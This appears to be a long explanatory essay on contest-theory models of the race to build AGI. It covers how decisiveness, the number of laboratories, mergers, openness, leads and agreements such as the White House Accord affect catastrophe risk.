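Halving decisiveness reduces the factor by which a year's lead multiplies the odds from 2.5 to 1.6. This change alone cuts the risk by 26 percentage points. Doubling decisiveness adds only 6 points, because the fixed 5 percent for safety limits research to at most 95 percent.

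The common rule's 69 months depends on the strong assumption that the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times their initial computing power, and even 0.06 percent of that supports a lot of research. Investors seem unlikely to pay for such growth while capability research has nearly stopped, unless customers are buying almost all the computing power. Gan acknowledges that the model takes this growth as given. The rule limited to 12 months' delay is easier to imagine, but it removes only 28 of the 75 percentage points of risk.

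### How much of the gap the contest explains

The risk is 69 percentage points higher when the laboratories race than under the common rule. Gan measures how much of this gap the contest causes by awarding the prize by lottery, regardless of who arrives first. The laboratories then cut research to 0.33 percent, and the risk falls by 63 points to 12 percent. That is 91 percent of the gap, so the hazard externality seems to account for very little of it.

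But if each laboratory first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, while the contest continues, it compares the value of a month with 2.75 percent instead of 8.25 percent. It then does 3.1 percent research, and the risk is 33 percent. Removing the contest after that lowers the risk to 6 percent, and that reduction is only 39 percent of the gap.

The two answers differ because the forces multiply each other. The contest gives a laboratory 2.5 percent a month for arriving early, which has the effect of 7.5 percent because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard. Removing either force therefore also removes most of the harm from the other. Gan averages the results from the two orders of removal and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. The average is a fair way to divide the blame, but the relevant figures for a government that can change only one force are 91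 percent for ending the contest and 61 percent for making laboratories answer for the full hazard.

None of these percentages is estimated from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also judged that government limits on risk would lower the 75 percent to about 40, and Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would do the same. Gan fits decisiveness to an assumed racing speed of 50 percent research, so the 7.5 percent a month attributed to the contest is what remains unexplained at that speed after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality.

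Decisiveness cannot be fitted if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of it then makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. If decisiveness stays at its baseline value, the laboratories race at the 95 percent ceiling when the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months. With the same decisiveness but a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, they do 8 percent research and the risk is 49 percent.

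The results depend most on the level of risk. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the contest's average share of the gap in Gan's model falls from 65 to 44 percent, and the hazard externality explains more of it. At a 10 percent risk, the value of a month at the racing pace is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent from discounting and the hazard externality, so the laboratories would do more than 50 percent research even if speed won them nothing. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk of catastrophe, but Gan argues that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

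The risks in the model are the ones the laboratories themselves believe in, since those beliefs determine how they behave. A laboratory that privately puts the risk at 5 percent doesn't need a large prize to race. Its speed is then poor evidence of how decisive the contest is, and reducing the prize might not slow it much. The contest is most plausibly the main cause of racing when laboratories sincerely expect a high risk and race anyway.

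### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear.

Sharing a frontier would also remove the hazard externality. When laboratories work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up. When they share a frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up and adds a third as much hazard, so it makes the same choice as the industry would. Average research falls to 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent when only the contest is removed.

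Gan points out that real releases fall short of this. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, findings it never publishes give it a private reason to speed up, and foreign rivals can read whatever it does publish. A laboratory can also get ahead at its rivals' expense by reading their findings and hiding its own, so somebody would have to check that nothing was held back. That could be harder than checking how much computing power goes into research. The model also leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm, because the catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI.

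### When only one laboratory slows down

If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, and this 18-point reduction is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The careful laboratory arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize, by Gan's formula, drops from 33 to about 1 percent.

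The rivals respond so little because the laboratory's withdrawal affects them in two opposite ways. Each now has nearly an even chance of the prize, and a month's lead changes the odds most when a race is even, so each has more reason to speed up. But each also expects to earn more and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. Gan shows that when one of *n* laboratories holds back slightly, the others slow down on balance if the prize is more than *n*(*n* − 2) times the stake that each keeps, and speed up if it is less. With three laboratories the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio in the baseline, so a small act of restraint there does not change the others' speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments and find that such commitments can improve welfare in some environments.

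A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold either. At that pace, a laboratory that secretly arrived a month early would raise its expected earnings by 2.75 percent, while the added hazard would lower them by less than 0.1 percent. In Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. If real laboratories noticed a cheat in time, they might be able to punish it by speeding up, which would make a promise easier to keep.

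### The White House Accord

The closest American AI companies have come to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five leading developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

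The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from arriving early as before. Its audits could still lead laboratories to take more care. If every laboratory raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising the research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all their remaining computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

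Better safety research has a similar side effect, because it leads the laboratories to speed up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent once the laboratories sped up. The faster pace would cancel about a quarter of the improvement.

Gan does not model the audits, so these figures show what extra safety work could achieve, not whether the accord will produce any. An auditor with the power to delay a training run would also affect speed, but the companies have not so far promised to grant that power. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they have agreed to appoint outside auditors and internal monitoring teams by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and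 set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord says that its steps might later become law. Gan notes that this would make the audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed. A common rule on speed would raise a different legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting agreements on pace from antitrust law would be harmless.

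## The number of competitors

Governments can already influence the number of competitors by deciding which companies may merge, whereas a common limit on speed might need a new law or an exemption from competition law. Fewer competitors usually spend less in total, although each may spend more. The models differ on whether fewer competitors would also make the race safer.

### How many enter and what they spend

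When equal contestants compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, their number affects spending as follows:

| Contestants | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Adding a second contestant increases total spending by far the most, because a contestant without a rival wins no matter how little it spends. Each later entrant makes a little extra spending less likely to win the prize, so the existing contestants cut back, but by less than the entrant spends.

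The expected gain in the last column, *V*/*n*², attracts new contestants. If each has to pay a fixed cost *F* to enter, they keep entering until *V*/*n*² falls to about *F*, so about √(*V*/*F*) of them enter. With a prize of 100, five enter if *F* is 4 and two enter if *F* is 25. In both cases, their total spending equals the prize. Five contestants spend 80 on competing and 20 on entering, while two spend 50 on each. A higher entry cost therefore reduces spending on competing but not total spending.

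Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion to the winner, and a laboratory has to spend $100 billion before it can compete. The formula then gives ten entrants. If the cost of entry quadrupled, the number would fall to five.

The figures in the table depend on the distribution of luck that Tullock's formula implies. *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2019) shows that with other distributions, both individual and total effort can rise, fall or peak as the number of contestants grows. A little extra effort changes the result only when a contestant would otherwise have tied with its best rival. With more rivals, the best of them is likely to be luckier, so the benefit of extra effort depends on how often a contestant's own luck is that good. If luck is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, each contestant's effort stays the same however many rivals it has.

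Adding contestants can reduce total effort if luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are fairly common. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given level of luck halves whenever that level doubles, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. By Drugov and Ryvkin's formula, going from two contestants to three then halves each contestant's effort and cuts total effort by a quarter. AI research might be like this if one rare idea could outweigh years of steady progress.

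### Removing the strongest competitor

In an all-pay auction, who competes can matter more than how many compete. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found in *Rigging the lobbying process* that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

Suppose a political favour is worth 100, 40 and 38 to three lobbyists. The third stays out, as the weakest contestant does whenever all the valuations differ. The first bids 20 on average. The second bids nothing 60 percent of the time and averages 8 overall, so the politician collects 28 on average. If the politician excludes the first lobbyist, the other two are almost equal. They bid about 19 and 18 on average, and the politician collects about 37.

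If the AGI race resembles an all-pay auction, forcing out a dominant laboratory would make the remaining ones race harder, so anyone who wants less racing has a reason to keep it in. Adding one dominant laboratory to an evenly matched pair would reduce total spending, but adding two equally dominant ones would raise it to 100.

Handicapping the leader has an even larger effect. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, point out that the politician need not give the prize to the highest bidder. If the strongest lobbyist has to outbid the second by almost 60 to win, it bids almost 60 more, because that is what it expected to gain. The politician then collects nearly 88 and no longer has a reason to exclude the strongest lobbyist. A safety rule that slowed only the leading AI laboratory could likewise make that laboratory spend more to stay ahead.

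The exclusion principle also requires the organiser to know who is strongest. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* (Bertoletti, 2006) shows that it fails when the organiser knows only that the valuations are independent draws from the same distribution, provided the distribution meets a standard condition on its shape. A government that could not tell which laboratory was ahead would therefore have no reason to expect more spending from a smaller field.

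The principle also fails when luck plays a large part. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proves that it does not apply to a lottery contest (a Tullock contest with *r* = 1). With the same three valuations, all three lobbyists enter the lottery and spend about 33 in total, compared with about 19 if the strongest is excluded.

The difference arises because a weak contestant in a lottery always has some chance of winning, so a strong rival does not deter it. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* explains that spending depends much more on the gap between the contestants in an all-pay auction than in a lottery. With two contestants, the lottery draws more spending than the auction when one contestant values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. Whether removing the leader would speed up or slow down the AGI race therefore depends on how decisive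 research spending is, which nobody has measured.

### Why a buyer of research might want only two firms

Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found conditions under which the organiser of a research contest should admit only the two most efficient firms if it wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. According to Dizdar (2021), everyone has to know the firms' costs, the organiser has to be able to charge every firm the same entry fee, and the differences between their costs have to meet a fairly restrictive condition.

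To see why two firms can be enough, suppose equal firms compete with *r* = 1 and the organiser wants 60 units of research. It must offer a prize of 120 with two firms, but only 90 with three. But each firm expects a profit of 30 when there are two, and 10 when there are three. The organiser can take these profits back through the entry fee, so it pays 60 either way. If each firm also has a set-up cost of 5, the fee must be 5 lower, so the research costs 70 with two firms and 75 with three. Less efficient firms would raise the cost further.

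Dizdar calculates how much more, in the worst case, a contest between the two most efficient firms costs than one with the ideal number of firms. The calculation supports small contests, with some notable exceptions.

A government that commissioned AGI could use this argument, but it cannot set the prize in a race already under way. If the prize stays at 100, reducing the number of laboratories from ten to two lowers their total spending from 90 to 50 but raises what each spends from 9 to 25. That would improve safety if the danger grew with total spending, but worsen it if the danger depended on how much the top spender spent.

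### When more firms mean more danger

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competition makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed.

A small firm gains more, relative to its size, from going faster. Suppose each firm's chance of building AGI first equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent, from 50 percent to 50.25 percent. With ten equal firms, the same increase in speed raises its chance by about 0.9 percent, from 10 percent to 10.09 percent. If a firm cares mainly about its chance of winning, having more competitors therefore gives it a stronger reason to take resources away from safety.

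A simplified example shows why racing can be rational beyond a critical number of firms, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, including those that didn't race. If AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, building it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the winner. At a risk of 40 percent it is worth −20, so even the winner would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that lets a rival build equally risky AGI expects −80, so it still races because winning is 60 better than losing.

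In this example, the value of winning becomes negative once the risk exceeds one third. Adding firms raises the risk, and with enough firms it exceeds that level.

The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It could also explain why they call for regulation. A firm that feels forced to compete but would prefer that there were no race gains from rules that also bind its rivals, so it may support them out of self-interest.

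Extra resources per firm can make AGI safer when there are fewer competitors than that critical number, but they make it more dangerous when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three firms and safer in a crowded one. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda prefers limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

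### When two is the worst number

Polborn, who also co-authored the later paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A single developer would win anyway, so it would have no reason to take risks. The danger is greatest with two developers, and each additional one makes the others more careful.

A developer loses just as much from extinction however many others die with it, whereas an ordinary polluter suffers a smaller share of its own damage as the number of victims grows. With more rivals, the developer runs the same added risk for a smaller gain, because extra strength is less likely to decide the contest. If the decisiveness *r* is 3, making a technology 1 percent stronger adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of beating one equal rival, but only 0.27 points to the chance of beating nine equal rivals.

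The table shows the lowest risk of catastrophe that equal developers can sustain in equilibrium, assuming that their gain from winning is a tenth of their loss from a catastrophe and that the risk rises in proportion to the restraint they give up.

| Developers | Risk when *r* = 3 | Risk when *r* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's own formula makes large groups look safer than this. For ten developers and an *r* of 30, it gives a risk of only 21 percent. But the formula accounts only for what a developer would gain by going slightly further than the others. At a risk of 21 percent, a developer that went 10 percent further would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, which is well worth the added risk. Large steps stop being worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 34 percent. Two is still the worst number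 of developers in the example, but in a very decisive contest, extra competitors help much less than the formula implies.

The result also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the developers already in the race. Suppose two developers both value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a third enters that values winning at three tenths of that loss. With *r* = 3, the lowest sustainable risk rises from 6.7 to about 15 percent, because the keenest developer determines how much risk they all take. A larger field is more likely to include an unusually reckless developer.

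### Gan's two ways of counting danger

In Gan's main calculation, laboratories race harder when there are more of them. The second column gives the reduction in hazard each laboratory would require before accepting a month's delay.

| Laboratories | Required reduction | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
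| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A single laboratory would make the same choice as an industry under a common rule. Each additional laboratory gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the industry's hazard that each takes into account. Adding a fifth laboratory has no further effect, because four already put all the computing power they can into research.

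This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so if a fourth laboratory entered, each of the other three would have to become less dangerous. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the laboratories' incentives, not to predict what happens when a real competitor enters.

Alternatively, each laboratory can have its own fixed hazard. A newcomer then leaves the others' hazard unchanged and affects only the contest between them. It adds a rival to overtake, but it also brings its own stake to the industry, so the prize becomes a smaller share of what there is to earn. The incentive to race peaks with three laboratories, when the contest adds 7.5 percent a month to the required reduction, compared with 6.75 percent with two, 7.2 percent with four and 6.75 percent with five.

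The total danger does not peak where the incentive to race does. Two laboratories have the same incentive to race as five, but Gan's figures imply a risk of 51 to 60 percent with two and 83 to 90 percent with five. The risk is higher with five because, at the same speed, more laboratories have more systems that can go wrong.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a laboratory would lose in a catastrophe. In Polborn's example, a developer loses ten times the value of winning, and most of that loss does not depend on the number of rivals. In Gan's model, a laboratory loses only its expected earnings. Each new rival reduces those earnings, so the laboratory has less to lose.

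Changing this one assumption reverses Polborn's result. With *r* = 1 and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the lowest sustainable risk falls from 2.3 percent with two developers to 0.9 percent with ten. If the developers fear only losing the prize, the same increase in competitors raises that risk from 33 to 47 percent. Polborn's theorem therefore applies only when winning is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. That condition seems to hold for extinction, since executives presumably care about more than lost profits. Gan's assumption fits a lesser disaster that mainly wipes out the industry's earnings, such as an accident that leads governments to ban the technology.

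The models also differ on whether the total risk rises with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory independently had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 19 percent with two laboratories and 41 percent with five. In Polborn's model, it would be 10 percent in both cases. This assumption is plausible for AI if all the laboratories train similar systems with the same hidden flaw.

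Finally, the models make different assumptions about a new competitor's resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new laboratory a full supply of chips. Polborn's developers need no resources, so working faster never diverts resources from safety. A fixed pool is the better description over a year or two, when a newcomer has to outbid existing laboratories for chips and researchers. Over a longer period, the newcomer's investors would pay for additional chips to be made.

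### Merging laboratories or admitting new ones

In both Polborn's and Gan's models, risk changes most between one laboratory and two. In Gan's main calculation, cutting the number of laboratories from three to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, but cutting it from five to four does not lower the risk. In Polborn's model, any merger that leaves at least two developers makes things slightly worse, unless it removes the most reckless one.

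Gan's comparison leaves out the computing power that laboratories would pool in a real merger. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so a merged laboratory with twice the chips would advance 41 percent faster if it devoted the same share of its compute to research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about consolidation, because larger firms in a less crowded race would put more of their resources into safety.

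The effect of a merger also depends on which competitors merge. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100, 40 and 38, suppose the two followers merged into one contestant with a valuation of 80. Average spending would rise from 28 to 72 because the leader would then face a serious rival.

New entrants could also undo a merger. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five laboratories enter a Tullock contest with *r* = 1. If mergers reduced them to three, a fourth could expect to gain 100/16 − 4 = 2.25 by entering, and a fifth could then break even. To keep the number at three, a government would have to restrict entry as well as approve the mergers.

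Adding a competitor can help if the newcomer is careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. The first benefit requires that the danger come from whichever developer builds AGI, so that a win by the public project replaces a riskier one. If the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, a public project could help only by changing what its rivals do.

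## Unequal competitors and the effect of a large lead

Two contestants usually spend less when one is much stronger than the other. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. It is one argument for protecting a lead in the AGI race, since a race with a clear leader might be calmer than a close one. But a race with less spending can still be dangerous, because a trailing competitor that expects to lose may take risks that an equal rival would not.

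### Why unequal contestants spend less

Take a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, in which the prize is worth *v*₁ to the stronger contestant and *v*₂ to the weaker. The earlier condition for the best effort, applied to each valuation, gives

*v*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 and *v*₂*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1.

Dividing one condition by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *v*₁/*v*₂, so the two spend in proportion to their valuations. Putting this back into either condition gives total spending of

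*x*₁ + *x*₂ = *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

If the prize is worth 100 to both competitors, they spend 50 in total. If it is worth 100 to one and 25 to the other, they spend only 20, with the stronger spending 16 and the weaker 4.

Both contestants have cut back from 25, the stronger to 16 and the weaker to 4. The stronger doesn't need to spend 25 against such a weak rival. If it did, the weaker would do best to spend nothing, because its first dollar would only just pay for itself. When the stronger spends only 16, it becomes worthwhile for the weaker to spend 4.

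Part of the fall from 50 to 20 occurs because the two competitors value the prize less on average. If both valued it at 62.5, the average of 100 and 25, they would together spend 31. Inequality accounts for the remaining fall from 31 to 20.

A technical lead can make the contest unequal even when both laboratories value the prize equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each, but a dollar of spending is four times as effective at the leader. The leader then wins 80 percent of the time, and each laboratory spends 16, compared with 25 if they were evenly matched. By the earlier formula *x* = *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*, a contestant spends most when its chance of winning, *p*, is one half, so both laboratories spend more as the laggard catches up.

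### Races with several rounds

The effect is stronger in a race with several rounds, because a contestant that falls behind has to win more of the remaining rounds than its rival to get anything. Suppose two equally able laboratories compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to win two rounds, each a Tullock contest with *r* = 1.

At one round each, the last round is an ordinary contest for 100. Each laboratory spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. At 1–0, the leader gets 100 if it wins the next round and can expect 25 if it loses, so the round is worth 75 to it. The laggard can expect 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so the round is worth only 25 to it. Their spending follows from the formula for unequal valuations:

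| Score | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16 | 16 | 33 |
| 1–0 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The laggard is just as able as the leader, but its chance of winning the prize is now 12.5 percent, compared with 25 percent if the two had kept spending equal amounts. In an all-pay auction, the laggard would give up after losing one round, because it would expect no profit from a deciding round between equals even if it reached one.

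In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers found this pattern in models of patent races, where the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder when the gap closes. Kai Konrad later treated discouragement as a general feature of contests with several stages. How well it describes AI depends on whether a lead carries over from one generation of models to the next. If a laboratory that loses one round can copy the winner's methods, it starts the next round closer to the winner and has less reason to give up.

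### What golfers do when Tiger Woods plays

The best-known field evidence comes from the economist Jennifer Brown's study of American professional golf tournaments from 1999 to 2006, when Tiger Woods was far better than anyone else. Woods did not play every tournament, so Brown could compare the same golfer's scores on the same course with and without him, allowing for the weather and the strength of the field. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), the more skilled players took nearly one more stroke per tournament when Woods took part. Those with no realistic chance of winning did no worse, which suggests that harder courses did not explain the difference. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. Brown concluded that players were trying less hard, although some told her they might have been trying too hard.

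Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman reanalysed the data and disputed the result for two reasons, according to *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017). First, the effect shrank when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. Second, Brown's main calculations allowed for a golfer having a good or bad season, but not for everyone in a tournament facing the same greens and hole positions. Difficult conditions can worsen everyone's scores together, so a hundred bad scores from one such week are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

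Babington and colleagues repeated the study with both corrections. They estimate that players ranked in the top 20 took 1.1 more strokes over a tournament when Woods played, compared with 1.4 in Brown's published results. But the margin of error runs from about one stroke fewer to three strokes more, so the data are consistent with no effect or with one larger than Brown's.

They looked for the same effect with Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and with Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in skiing, but found no reliable sign that any of the three discouraged their closest rivals. Lower-ranked men were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part, whereas one would expect fewer of them to finish if outclassed skiers took desperate risks. Brown found no sign of riskier play among golfers either.

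This is weak evidence for or against a discouragement effect among AI laboratories. Scores and race times measure effort only indirectly, and a golfer who cannot beat Woods can still earn good money by coming second. The effect should be larger when there are only two contestants and the loser gets little.

### When the laggard gambles

The discouragement effect concerns how much contestants spend, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would deploy a dangerous technology before it knew how to use it safely. Two states learn about the technology at a rate that depends on luck, and each can pass through three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more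 likely to cause a disaster for both states. At the third level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe and effective.

A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, which measures the enmity between the states and is always below 1. Suppose the laggard can deploy a crude version that wins 15 percent of the time, causes a disaster 10 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. If the laggard is sure to lose unless it deploys, waiting lowers its utility by *e*, while deploying lowers it by 0.10 + 0.75*e* on average. It deploys if *e* is above 0.4. If the crude version won only 2 percent of the time, with the same risk of disaster, the laggard would deploy only if *e* were above 0.83.

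Now suppose the laggard has caught up and can build an equally effective version that causes a disaster only 1 percent of the time and wins 24 percent of the time. If both states wait, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected loss from waiting is *e*/2. The expected loss from deploying early is 0.01 + 0.75*e*/2, which is smaller if *e* is above 0.08. So when enmity is very low, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. When enmity is moderate, equal rivals take small risks but a laggard takes none, so a gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is high, a tie is safer because a laggard takes a large risk that it wouldn't need to take if it caught up.

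*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the same conclusion for the full model, finding that the laggard gambles when the rivals are highly adversarial and the gap isn't too large. The leader may then take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard with almost no chance of winning stays out, so risk is often lowest when the gap is very large. Risk can rise sharply as an incapable laggard becomes capable.

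In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues described earlier, states that learn they are close in capability cut safety drastically. The model by Stafford and colleagues differs in assuming that a laggard's chance of success with a crude system does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. That could be true of a rushed cyberweapon, but it is less plausible in a race to build the first AGI, where a laboratory two years behind cannot get there first by skipping three months of tests. Laggards that gamble on a crude system are therefore a bigger worry if a state could gain a decisive advantage from a system well short of AGI.

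Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is low (*e* = 0.3) and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version that a state can build has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys while the lead lasts. If safety research brings that chance below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall risk rises sharply. Further safety improvements then reduce it. When enmity is higher, states are already willing to deploy riskier versions, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

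### When a frontrunner would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of what a leader does. It responds to the objection that no state would join a moratorium on superintelligence, because a state that stopped would hand victory to its rival. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work.

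Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *V*, where *V* is the prize. If a state that paused wins, there is no risk of catastrophe. If a state that raced wins, the outcome is safe with probability *q*, and otherwise a catastrophe costs both states *C*. They set *q* at 0.85, based on surveys of AI researchers.

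Hirshleifer's difference form, with decisiveness *k*, turns the frontrunner's lead into its chance of winning, which is the same whether both states race or both pause. If only one of them races, its odds of winning are multiplied by exp(*k*(1 − *q*)), or about 4.5 when *k* is 10. Write *p* for a state's chance of winning when both pause. If its rival pauses, it does best to pause too as long as

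*C* ≥ *V*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − exp(−*k*(1 − *q*))) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

With *V* = 1 and *k* = 10, the right-hand side is about 5.2(1 − *p*) − 1. A similar formula shows that the state does best to pause even against a racing rival if *C* is at least 19.7(1 − *p*) − 1. In both cases a weaker state must fear catastrophe more before it will pause, because it gains more from extra speed.

The table applies these formulas to two equal states, and to a frontrunner that would win 90 percent of the time if both paused.

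| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Frontrunner with a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race (15% risk) | Both race (15%) |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race (15%) | Only the laggard races (5%) |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both race or both pause (15% or 0) | Only the laggard races (5%) |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause (15% or 0) | Both pause (0) |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause (0) | Both pause (0) |

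A lead this large makes the laggard less willing to accept a joint pause, which requires a *C* of 3.7 instead of 1.6. But it also lets the laggard rely on the frontrunner to pause, because the frontrunner does so anyway once *C* is above 1. Equal states, by contrast, have to trust each other to pause when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *V* is 0.7, equal states can sustain a joint pause once *C* reaches 0.8. Lower decisiveness does more to reduce the need for trust. If *k* is 5, each of two equal states pauses whatever the other does once *C* is above 2.2, instead of 8.9.

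The word "pause" is misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a moratorium. Under a real ban, a state that complied could not win, so a state that broke the ban alone would be sure to win. If equal states valued the ban at 0.5, the same as an even chance of a safe win, they would comply only if *C* were at least 2.3, rather than 1.6.

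Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of *C* is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause; a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future; and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are signs of concern, but *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, so it could have stayed the same or fallen if governments have also come to expect more from superintelligence.

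### Whether a lead buys safety

The case for protecting a lead is that only a laboratory with a lead can slow down without falling behind. A laboratory a year ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first.

But the leader has to choose to use its lead this way, and doing so lowers its chance of winning even if it stays in front. With Gan's fitted value for decisiveness, a laboratory one year ahead of a single rival has a 71 percent chance of winning the commercial prize. Using up half the lead would lower this to 61 percent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 percent. It pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about as bad as a safe win would be good. A leader that fears catastrophe less than that keeps racing, and the risk of catastrophe is then 15 percent,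 the same as in a race between equals.

Trying to build a lead is also a form of racing. In the example with several rounds, a laboratory that wins the first round can expect a net gain of 67 from the rest of the race, while the loser can expect less than 2. The laboratories compete for that difference in the first round. They spend less once one of them is ahead, but over the whole race they spend 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single contest for the same prize. A government that said it wanted a large lead so that it could be careful later would give its rival the same reason to hurry as one that only wanted to win.

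These objections count less against keeping an existing lead than against trying to create one. Even with an existing lead, though, a wider gap may push the laggard to take more risks if it still has a chance and dreads losing. If it has fallen so far behind that it gives up, the leader can take its time. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader so that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as a general rule, and think reducing the enmity between rivals may work better.

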